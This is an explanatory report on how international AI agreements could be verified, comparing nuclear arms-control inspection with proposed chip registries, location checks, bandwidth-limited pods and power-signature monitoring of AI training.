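# Designs for verifying international AI agreements modeled on nuclear arms-control inspection

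## What did nuclear inspection achieve, and does it carry over to AI?

Under an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments would accept limits on how they and the companies in their territory build or use AI systems. Each government would want evidence that the others were complying. Verification is any process by which one party checks whether another complies. It is separate from enforcement, which is what the parties do once they find a violation.

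Designs for verifying AI agreements mostly concern large AI models. A model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Developers set these numbers in a training run, a computation that can occupy thousands of AI chips for weeks or months. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are data-center processors specialized for AI work. The same chips can also run the finished model to produce answers, which is called inference. Compute means either AI chips or the amount of calculation they perform, measured in operations.

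Three studies set out how such verification might work. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker examined half a century of nuclear inspection to see which of its methods and political difficulties would carry over to AI. He was at Stanford and did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. In 2024, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed mechanisms for verifying agreements on AI development. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, at the University of Oxford, published a study in 2025 of how states could verify AI agreements. Baker's study draws on the nuclear record throughout, while the MIRI and Oxford reports use parts of it and add computing methods that have no nuclear counterpart.

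Baker argues that verification matters because it affects states' incentives. When checks are weak, a state has less to fear from cheating and more reason to cheat early in case its rival does, and the other parties are less likely to stop it in time.

### Three systems of nuclear verification

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. The agency calls its system of declarations and inspections "safeguards". Its inspectors track uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both elements are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. A simple ban would not work, because centrifuges that make reactor fuel can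 be rearranged to make weapon material.

Each state declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the material inside them, and the inspectors audit the accounts. They count containers, weigh them, scan them with radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. They make quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch a state that takes a lot of material from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to catch one that takes a little from many. For the most sensitive material, the agency chooses sample sizes that give a 90 to 95% chance of catching a diversion. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material. Visits typically come every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. To protect industrial secrets, officials of the host state may escort the inspectors, and the agency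 promises to keep what it learns confidential. The agency's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million.

The first missile agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote surveillance because Soviet negotiators feared espionage and refused inspections. Three later treaties added inspections. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned intermediate-range missiles, and START I and New START later cut long-range weapons. Each side declared the number, type and location of its missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other's declared bases a fixed number of times a year, between 10 and 28 depending on the treaty. Inspectors mostly counted and measured items at these bases. Each side still relied on satellites and spies to find secret ones. At a few missile assembly plants, teams of 30 foreign monitors lived beside the site and checked every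 outgoing load large enough to hold a banned missile, but never entered the plant.

Warheads were harder to inspect, because New START required inspectors to count the warheads on a missile, and warhead design is among a state's most closely held secrets. The hosts therefore opened the front end of the missile and laid a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could count the objects without learning their technical characteristics. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar solution under the INF Treaty. Two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Both methods let inspectors check what the treaty required while keeping the rest of the weapon hidden, and inspectors of AI hardware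 would need to do the same.

Test bans require the least access. The International Monitoring System, a planned global network of 300 sensor stations, detects the waves a nuclear explosion sends through the ground, sea and air, and the particles it releases. Analysts work out where the explosion took place, much as they locate an earthquake. The sensors work at a distance, so states have little to declare and few secrets to protect. Sensors cannot always settle a doubtful case, so the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would allow challenge inspections, meaning inspections of a suspect place that nobody declared. The treaty has not taken effect because too few of the required states have ratified it.

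States were already arguing over on-site inspections in early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year under a complete test ban and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not technical findings from seismology. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that would have required on-site inspection.

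### What the inspectors caught and what they missed

Baker finds that the strongest widely used system of each kind has had no known major failure. No state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under safeguards. The test-ban sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Under the three missile treaties with extensive inspection, the only accusation of serious secret cheating came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States charged Russia with testing a banned missile. American officials made the charge about five years after the missile's development began, but before Russia had finished testing it. Baker tentatively judges the monitoring adequate.

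Earlier safeguards did much worse. The original agreements aimed to verify what states declared, and Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities without the agency noticing. Iraq came closest to a bomb. Part of its secret program ran in buildings next to the ones that inspectors were visiting, and it came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. According to the historians Baker consulted, the negotiators left this gap because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plant, thought most states couldn't produce their own nuclear material from start to finish, and considered far-reaching inspection politically impossible.

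The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program made stronger inspections possible. The IAEA began to take environmental samples, wiping surfaces to pick up stray particles of nuclear material, and it negotiated the Additional Protocol, which widens its power to look for undeclared sites. A state that adopts the protocol reports more of its nuclear activities, including research and centrifuge manufacturing, and gives inspectors access, with some qualifications, to almost any location. Each state has to ratify the protocol separately, and many have not.

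The agency still depends on others to tell it where to look. It has investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers as a result of the country's defeat.

This record is limited evidence that inspection works because, as Baker acknowledges, few states have tested the stronger systems. He knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons program while applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three Iranian sites, but Iran's limited cooperation kept them from learning the details. Neither side of the missile treaties is widely thought to have attempted the worst violation, keeping far more weapons than the treaties allowed. Inspections may have deterred such attempts, or neither side may have wanted the extra missiles.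 With so few attempts, we cannot tell from a clean record which explanation is right, and a perfectly hidden program would not appear in the record at all.

### Since 2023

Baker's evidence ends in early 2023, and two of the systems he studied have since run into trouble. The United States and Russia had already halted New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia then suspended its participation during its invasion of Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) noted on their arms-control podcast, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, that this left the two countries without a bilateral limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. President Trump wants a replacement that includes China. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has less reason to accept limits because it has a little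 over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. The three presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 produced no major breakthrough.

In Iran, inspectors have had no access to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. By the IAEA's last figure, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by November 2026 it had gone unchecked for seventeen months, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025, because the first inspection was due on the day the bombing began. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant. *West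 presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board. Iran replies that it cannot discuss inspections under threat of attack, and at the end of November it again rejected the demands and asked for condemnation of the strikes, according to ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

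Neither case contradicts Baker's finding about detection. Russia left openly, Iran refuses openly, and Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol before the bombing. But both cases show that his "no known major failure" leaves out a major limitation, which is that inspectors need the government's consent. When a government withdraws it, the other parties learn that something is wrong but can no longer track the material.

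### Baker's argument for AI

Baker applies the nuclear lessons only to rules on training with very large numbers of AI chips, because chips are easier to track than algorithms or data. One such rule would require a developer to stop training a model once it reached a set score on a test of hacking ability. Inspectors would check compliance using features built into the chips, such as an activity log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The researcher Yonadav Shavit described a technical version of this idea in 2023.

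Based on the nuclear negotiations, Baker expects the main obstacles to verifying an AI agreement to be secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent. He argues that two preparations would reduce each obstacle to a level that states have managed before. Researchers would have to develop affordable ways to inspect AI hardware without exposing secrets or creating security holes. Governments would have to set up a limited verification system early, with legal powers and methods that they could expand later.

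One secrecy concern is that states would have to reveal where their AI chips are. Baker answers that nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The bombing of Iran, which happened after he wrote, makes this precedent less reassuring, because a government asked to list its most important data centers may now fear that the list could help an enemy choose targets. The other concern is that inspectors will steal code or weights. If the secret-protecting methods exist, states would still be uneasy about having foreigners near sensitive equipment, but they accepted this around centrifuges and covered warheads.

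Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centers would cost no more than nuclear safeguards, provided the rules cover only the largest training projects. Redesigned chips and lost computing time would add to that cost, and he is counting on future research to reduce these additional expenses.

Baker has the most history to draw on for the third obstacle, because every one of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one. Safeguards first covered research reactors, then all declared facilities, and only in the 1990s expanded to include the search for undeclared ones. The superpowers let each other inspect intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. In the early years of safeguards, governments would have regarded unannounced inspections as an intolerable breach of sovereignty, but they later became a normal tool. Changes that the IAEA could adopt by majority vote came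 years sooner than those each state had to ratify, so Baker wants any first AI system to have flexible powers.

Baker's argument is careful, but it depends on preparations that he himself calls "tall orders". He considers a difficulty manageable if some nuclear system faced one at least as great, won adoption and worked. He applies that standard to each obstacle separately, so the precedents can come from different treaties, but a government negotiating over AI would face all three obstacles together. The first preparation, a way to inspect chips while keeping code and weights hidden, matters most. Without it, a data center has no equivalent of the soft cover over the warheads, and the secrecy problem is worse than anything in the nuclear record.

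### Where the analogy strains

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue that arms control has always rested on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm against objective standards. They write that there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it occurs, and that methods for interpreting models' inner workings are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

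Baker concedes much of this. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, and he knows of nothing similar for AI. No nuclear treaty ever required inspectors to verify what a piece of software does. He proposes counting chips, which are physical objects, and adds that few companies can make the most advanced ones, whereas uranium and the plants that process it are more widespread. This works for a limit on the size of training runs, because that is a limit on chips and time, and inspectors could in principle audit both. But a rule about what a model is able or inclined to do, such as the one on hacking ability, requires a test of the model itself, so counting chips doesn't answer the objection.

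Another weakness in the comparison is that no authority exists that could compel anyone to submit a list of AI hardware. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states, many of which depend on measuring nuclear material. Of the three tools it discusses at length, the most feasible for AI is a database of public information, modeled on one that the agency's software refreshes twice a day with news, scientific articles and social media posts. Anyone with funding could build it without a government's permission. It would help spot suspicious activity but fall far short of a verified count of chips. Voluntary reporting by AI companies ranks second. The itemized inventory, in which a data center would list all its hardware for a central authority, ranks last. Baker's approach depends on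 inventories of this kind. Krawec considers the idea sound but rates it low because no authority can require it, a gap that Baker's second preparation is meant to fill.

Governments may also care less about AI security than about nuclear arms control. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 persuaded world leaders to take arms control seriously, and Baker acknowledged in 2023 that AI security was a low priority by comparison, so states would probably tolerate less expense and intrusion. He expected the difference to shrink as the risks became more pressing. What happened in Iraq partly supports this, since one alarming failure led governments to accept inspections they had long refused. It is also a warning, because they strengthened the system only after a near miss.

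Fujimoto and Benz discuss other contrasts from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons, and AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Private ownership matters less for inspection than it seems, because safeguards already apply to many private nuclear energy companies. To keep pace with technical change, Baker suggests revising the compute threshold as algorithms improve, so that the rules still cover dangerous training runs when they need fewer chips. This too requires a treaty with flexible powers.

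Daley raises the harder problem of who would want such a treaty. Some nuclear agreements rested on rough parity, with each side resigned to being vulnerable to the other. If a large enough lead in AI could give a country a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading country would have little reason to let a rival monitor its progress, however well the inspectors protected its secrets. Baker does not try to solve this problem. He treats verification as one of several things that can make a negotiation fail, and most of his precedents involve governments that had already decided they wanted a deal.

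## How would inspectors find and count the AI chips?

If governments agreed to limit AI, inspectors would first have to learn how many AI chips each country had and where it kept them, because they could later check what a chip computes only if they knew about the chip. Baker worked out a scheme for tracking each chip from the factory to its destruction. He stresses that it is "not a policy suggestion". He wanted to show that inspectors could do the job mainly with methods that have worked in nuclear treaties, and he doesn't think that is enough to recommend the scheme.

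### From the factory to destruction

In Baker's imagined agreement, every AI chip has a unique identifier. Each state gives an international organization a registry of its AI chips, their locations and its machines for making them, and keeps the registry up to date. States may keep data-center chips only in factories, data centers, warehouses and plants that destroy old chips, or briefly in transit between them.

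A government could submit a false registry, but detailed lies are easier to expose. If it reported only a national total, inspectors would need to know about many of its sites to disprove it. If it reported site by site, a single visit could reveal a false entry. A detail of this kind contradicted Syria's account when the IAEA was investigating a suspected secret reactor. The government said it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, to shield radiation rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

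A chip factory could declare its machines honestly but understate its output. To catch this, inspectors could attach counters to the machines, look for undeclared purchases of materials, and check everything that leaves the gates, as the foreign monitors outside missile plants did. They would also compare the building with its declared floor plan to find hidden rooms, and search for unreported machines. To find a secret factory, they would rely on satellites, the sales records of companies that supply chip factories, and challenge inspections.

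Finding and counting AI chips is more practical because they depend on so few suppliers. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Three companies make most of the specialized memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for etching the chips. Huawei's chips, roughly 6% of the total in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain, so inspectors would also need access to factories in China.

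At data centers and warehouses, inspectors would pick chip identifiers at random from the registry, ask the operator to produce those chips, and confirm that each one was present and unaltered. An operator might claim that a missing chip had just left for another site, so Baker would require each site to keep a chip for a minimum time before sending it on.

Inspectors would also look for chips that were not on the list. They would count the chips in the server rooms, read some of their identifiers, and search the rooms that supposedly held no chips. Colleagues at the exits would make sure nobody moved chips out of a room before the search reached it. Between visits, cameras would record anyone removing chips or building new rooms.

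Cameras and GPS trackers would travel with shipments. Inspectors would watch chips being destroyed at the end of their life, because a state could otherwise claim to have melted chips it had kept. Alternatively, the owner could store old chips under watch until they were too outdated to matter.

Baker counts at least five layers of defense against a secret stock of chips and three against tampering, and he tentatively considers the scheme highly reliable. But the layers are less independent than this count suggests, because most of them depend on the government letting inspectors in. Iran has shown since 2025 that a government can shut off most monitoring at once.

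### Inspectors, or chips that report their own location

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two routes to a reliable chip registry. One is a simpler version of Baker's scheme, in which countries declare the data centers that house AI chips, owners register every chip and report every sale, and inspectors check a random sample. If inspections are too infrequent to catch someone borrowing chips between visits, the parties add cameras and jointly watched gates.

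Scher and Thiergart judged that governments could set up the registry in less than a year and the gate monitoring in less than two. They have low confidence in these estimates, which assume that governments worldwide would have the kind of political will the United States had after the September 11 attacks. The technology is ordinary, but countries would have to grant unusual access by letting foreign inspectors walk through their most valuable data centers and leave cameras there. Moving chips into fewer buildings would reduce the number of visits, but an enemy could then destroy the chips by hitting fewer targets.

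The second method needs less access. Servers at known places send a message to the chip and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server, and several servers together narrow down the area. A slow reply proves little. The method gives only a rough location, which could suit a government that does not want to disclose a data center's address.

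The chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, to show that the reply comes from the right chip. Anyone who extracted the key could have a different device answer in the chip's place. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would stay secret from a government that had the chip in its own laboratory. They estimated in 2024 that better-protected chips were at least two years away, and that replacing most of the old chips would take more than another year.

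A small secure processor mounted next to an existing chip might be quicker. A sealed case around both would destroy the chip if anyone opened it. Scher and Thiergart allowed one or two years to develop this device and another year to make it and fit it to existing chips. Inspectors would need to handle each chip to install the device, so they would have to find the chips first. Each government would also want proof that the other had not built in a secret way to extract the key.

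Those two years have passed. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s. The pressure to use it comes from American export controls, which restrict sales of AI chips to China. The proposed Chip Security Act would make companies verify where exported chips are and tell the Commerce Department when one moves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* explains that the bill does not specify a method and might allow on-site inspection. A House committee had advanced a version by July 2026, and the Senate's annual defense bill was likely to include it, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

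This is progress, but the bill covers only exported chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and an agreement between the United States and China would have to cover those chips too. Export officials also mainly face smugglers, whereas treaty inspectors would face a government that could take its time dismantling its own chips. The H100 demonstration shows that the timing works, but protecting the key is harder, and Scher and Thiergart's two-year estimate was for that part.

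### How many chips would inspectors have to examine?

Baker's answer comes from a short formula. Suppose that the registry lists N chips, and that M of them would have to be missing or altered for the violation to be serious. A chip chosen at random is in order with probability 1 − M/N, so the chance that n random choices all miss the violation is (1 − M/N) multiplied by itself n times. Inspectors who want to catch the violation with probability p need that chance to be no more than 1 − p. Solving for n, and multiplying by F, the number of times a year they repeat the exercise, gives:

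examinations per year = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Baker deliberately set N at 2.5 billion, far more than the number of AI chips in existence. He assumed that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year, and wanted a 90% chance of detection from one round of sampling a year (p = 0.9, F = 1). A more realistic N is about 20 million, Epoch AI's estimate of how many AI chips the five biggest designers had sold or delivered by the end of 2025. The table shows both cases.

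| Chips in the registry (N) | Missing or altered chips to detect (M) | Examinations per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 100,000 | about 58,000 |
| 2.5 billion | 10,000 | about 580,000 |
| 20 million | 100,000 | about 460 |
| 20 million | 10,000 | about 4,600 |
| 20 million | 1,000 | about 46,000 |

The number of chips has grown since 2025. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. But even if the total had doubled to 40 million, inspectors would need only about 9,200 examinations to detect 10,000 missing chips.

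The value of M matters more, because a violation one-tenth the size takes ten times as many checks to detect, and M is likely to shrink. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. Faster detection also requires more checks. To catch the loss of 10,000 chips within a month instead of a year, inspectors would have to sample every month and examine about 55,000 chips a year. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine. If they missed half of them, they would need about twice as many examinations.

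### What the inspections would cost

These numbers are small by the standards of nuclear inspection. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year. It verifies about 25,000 seals, and Baker assumes that it examines another 140,000 items when it takes inventories.

He also compared the cost of work interrupted by inspections in the two industries. Nuclear energy sales make up about 0.4% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. If inspections close the average nuclear facility for two days a year, the loss is about 0.002% of world product. For AI, he assumed that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day, and estimated a loss of 0.006%, three times as much.

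Baker warns that these are "extremely rough approximations". The two days and the 100 chips are assumptions. The AI figure treats AI chips as if they produced the entire world's output, which makes it much too high. But it also assumes a violation of 10,000 chips and one round of sampling a year, and it would rise to about 0.06% if M were 1,000. It further assumes that inspectors can check chip factories without stopping production, and Baker says that costs could otherwise be much higher. When he calls the costs of AI and nuclear inspection "roughly similar", he means that one is less than ten times the other. His calculation supports only the conclusion that the cost of sampling chips is unlikely to make an agreement unworkable unless M is very small.

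### Chips that nobody registered

Inspectors draw their sample from the registry, so random checks can't reveal a chip that was never in it. Smuggling shows how large this gap could be. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.) Even the low figure is 29 times the 10,000 chips in Baker's example. The American agency that enforces export controls on chips has so few resources that it has found stopping the trade "almost impossible", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

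Inspectors could instead look for secret data centers running unregistered chips. Scher and Thiergart think this is less reliable, because developers are learning to split a training run among distant sites. They calculate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide already have capacity for more than 10 megawatts, so a government could hide the chips in an ordinary one. Two 5,000-chip sites would hold the 10,000 chips in Baker's example. A determined government could afford to split a run among 20 such sites, even if doing so raised the cost by 30%.

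Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the most advanced AI chips from the fewer than 20 factories that make them. This also spares inspectors from visiting thousands of data centers that have no AI chips, including some that run secret government networks.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are more hopeful about searching from a distance. They note that infrared satellites can detect the heat AI chips give off, and that investigators can look for unexplained electricity use, chip imports and large payments. But they add that a government could evade detection by building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, putting the data center inside a power plant, or buying through shell companies. How well a search works depends mostly on the size of the site. Scher and Thiergart accept that remote searches may find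 data centers with more than 50,000 chips.

The best way to find smaller sites may be through people who know about them, since building and running a secret data center takes engineers, suppliers and guards, any of whom might talk. The United States already pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to create a similar program for chip smuggling, as NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reports. A strict government could keep its staff from contacting anyone abroad, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person.

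A tip from an employee or an intelligence agency is seldom proof. Other governments may suspect that a rival forged it, and a satellite picture of a large building with cooling equipment may have an innocent explanation. Challenge inspections let inspectors visit the suspected site to check. The IAEA's older agreements allowed special inspections of suspected sites, but in practice the agency needed credible evidence of a violation before it could request one, and it seldom made such requests. Iraq's secret program went unnoticed under those rules, so an AI agreement would do better to require less evidence from the start.

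The hardest chips to account for may be the millions that companies have already sold. Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them. To be sure that a new registry was missing fewer than 10,000 of 20 million chips, governments would have to register more than 99.95% of them. Comparing the registry with estimates of total sales would not reveal a gap that small, because most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Chip makers' sales records would be a better starting point, but they do not show every resale.

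Part of this problem would shrink over time. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if the world's total keeps growing that fast, the chips in use today will provide only about a sixth of it in two years. Older chips would then matter little in a race to build the largest model. But they would still matter under an agreement that banned models above a fixed level of ability, because better training methods would let a developer reach that level with fewer and older chips. Each year without a registry adds millions of chips that inspectors would later have to find, and Scher and Thiergart want governments to start tracking chips before any agreement exists.

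### What companies would have to do

Data-center operators would do most of the work. They would register their chips, report whenever a chip was moved, hand over floor plans and show inspectors any chip they asked to see. Inspections would have to be at short notice to be useful. The Additional Protocol allows some nuclear inspections with two hours' warning, and a data center serving many customers would need spare capacity to take machines offline that quickly. Small owners, such as universities and startups, might find these requirements too burdensome. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering them tax breaks or technical support if they move their chips into a large data center.

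A chip company's duties would depend on whether it designs or manufactures chips. A designer such as Nvidia would give each chip a hard-to-copy identifier and, on the second route, a well-protected key. It might also have to let foreign experts study its designs and test randomly chosen chips for hidden weaknesses, which would expose some of its most valuable trade secrets. A manufacturer such as TSMC would report its output and accept instruments on its machines and monitors at its gates.

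A developer that owns its data centers would also have an operator's duties. One that rents computing power would lose some time to inspections and would have to let its employees speak to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility of tracking the hundreds or thousands of people with the skills to build advanced AI or the chips it needs, to confirm that they are not working on a secret project. They rate this as feasible within a year but acknowledge concerns about privacy and sovereignty.

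## How could a data center show that it is not training a large model?

Once inspectors know where the AI chips are, they must find out what the chips are doing. This is hard because training a model and running a finished one (inference) use the same basic arithmetic. Inspectors could read all the code, but then they would see the weights and methods that companies and governments guard most closely. Scher and Thiergart looked for less revealing ways to tell training from inference.

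Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a government, which can run any code it likes on its own chips and is willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. A disguise that made training 20% slower might deter a company, but a government could easily afford it. They therefore want the checks to make a prohibited training run far more expensive, for example by making it take more than 100 times as long. They also assume strong political will, as they do for the chip registry.

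Their example is a rule that limits the total number of operations in a training run. They chose this measure of size because inspectors can check it more easily than how dangerous a model is. They acknowledge that size is an imperfect proxy for danger, since a model can also become dangerous through later training or the way people use it.

### Accounting for the chips' time

After locating the chips, inspectors would exclude hardware that could not contribute much to a large training run, such as ordinary computer processors and most gaming chips. Small groups of AI chips are harder to exclude, because a government could connect many such groups. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could safely ignore even sites with a few hundred AI chips. Manufacturers might one day sell chips that run models well but train them too poorly to matter. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of such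 chips as medium, with a lead time of one to four years, and note that owners could adapt some of today's inference chips for training.

The operator then has to account for the remaining chips' time, a process called compute accounting. A data center with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours available each day. The operator records what each chip did, inspectors confirm as much of the record as they can, and the operator shows that the unconfirmed hours are too few for a prohibited training run. Scher and Thiergart think operators could begin keeping the records in less than a year. They think the accounting itself could also begin in less than a year, but they give it only a medium rating.

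One difficulty is that a declared job may not account for all the work a chip did. Chips often repeat calculations during training because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. An operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations that took 1.5 × 10²⁵, and inspectors would have to make sure that the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations were repeated calculations and weren't used to train a second model in secret.

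Inspectors don't need to know exactly what a group of chips was doing if they can show that the chips are unable to take part in a large training run. Switching the chips off would prove this, but it would end every useful service they provide. Slow connections could prove it while leaving the chips running.

### Slow links between pods

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on different pieces of the data at the same time. After each round, they combine their results by exchanging a correction for every weight in the model. Inference needs no such exchange, since only the user's text goes in and the model's answer comes out. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into pods, small groups of chips with fast links to one another and a deliberately slow link to everything else.

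One worked example uses Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. Meta trained it in groups of 128 H100 chips, so the example uses pods of that size. Each correction to a weight takes up two bytes, so a pod has to send and receive about 810 gigabytes per round of training. A round lasts 6.2 seconds, so the link has to carry 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. When the same pod runs the finished model, it can read about 40,000 tokens, or fragments of words, each second. At 17 bits per token, that takes 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less than training requires.

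Researchers have found ways to train models with much less communication between chips. In one experiment with a model of 1.1 billion weights, each group of chips worked through 125 rounds before exchanging corrections, and the result was only slightly worse than ordinary training. Another team compressed the corrections 117-fold without hurting performance, although it was adjusting an existing model instead of training a new one. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a 100-fold reduction from each method, or 10,000-fold together. They describe this as a rough adjustment and a large source of error.

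| Flow of data through a pod's outside link | Rate per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training that communicates 10,000 times less | 13.1 megabytes |
| Suggested limit | 125 kilobytes |
| Running the model on text | about 85 kilobytes |

Limiting communication between pods to 125 kilobytes a second would leave enough bandwidth for text but slow training about 100-fold, even with methods designed to reduce communication. Developers can also give each pod different layers of the model, which requires less communication. Scher and Thiergart calculated that 128 pods training this way under the limit would process about 1,250 tokens a second, even with 100-fold compression, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's training run.

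The limit would also hinder permitted work. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days, so the operator would need a switch that opens the fast link, perhaps once every 48 hours. Services that produce images or video might need more bandwidth than the slow link provides. Some pods would have to handle only text, while others could carry larger files under closer supervision.

Inspectors could check the cables and switches with cameras and occasional visits, without seeing any code. They might also need to put each pod in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could defeat the bandwidth limit. Scher and Thiergart rate the method as highly feasible within two years. A government that left the agreement could quickly reconnect the fast cables, but the other parties would see this happen.

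### Signatures and sealed processors

Inspectors could also monitor chips from outside by measuring their power use or their traffic with other chips. These measurements alone are easy to fool, because an operator can make training less efficient until it resembles inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors briefly see the code, confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, and record the measurements as a signature. Inspectors would then monitor only the measurements, and ask to see the code again if these departed from the signature. To cheat, an operator would have to make training match the signature of a particular permitted job, which is harder than just making it look like something other than training.

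Scher and Thiergart rate signatures as highly feasible within two years. The main drawbacks are that inspectors would see secret code and would have to return whenever the operator introduced a new kind of work. To prevent leaks, governments might require inspectors to live at the site for a time with little contact with home.

A third method, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would seal a chip in a tamper-proof case with the processor that could prove the chip's location. The processor could also count operations, compare the chip's memory with the operator's records, or control which other chips it can communicate with. An international authority could update these rules remotely. It could also issue licenses that expire, so that a chip would stop working if its owner refused checks. If the case were secure enough, inspectors would not need to know where the chip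 was.

Scher and Thiergart give FlexHEG a medium rating and a lead time of two to five years, or one to three if engineers add the device to existing chips. FlexHEG's sealed processor would need a rule for deciding which calculations to stop, and its tamper-proof case would not make training and inference easier to tell apart.

### Trials of power monitoring

Researchers have begun to test power monitoring. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The chip's weight updates stood out most clearly.

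The researchers then disguised training in four ways. When the software had learned from three of the disguises and was tested on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases. In the remaining case it caught between 48% and 88%. That rose to at least 98% when they added a rule that looked for the brief dip in power during an update. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so training would take at most about three times as long. A government with billions to spend could accept that delay if the disguise worked.

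In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested Scher and Thiergart's signature idea directly. He recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from an H200 GPU and taught software only what permitted work looked like (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle). The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds.

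It also gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 monitored chips would have more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, so inspectors would need a quick way to distinguish harmless changes from violations.

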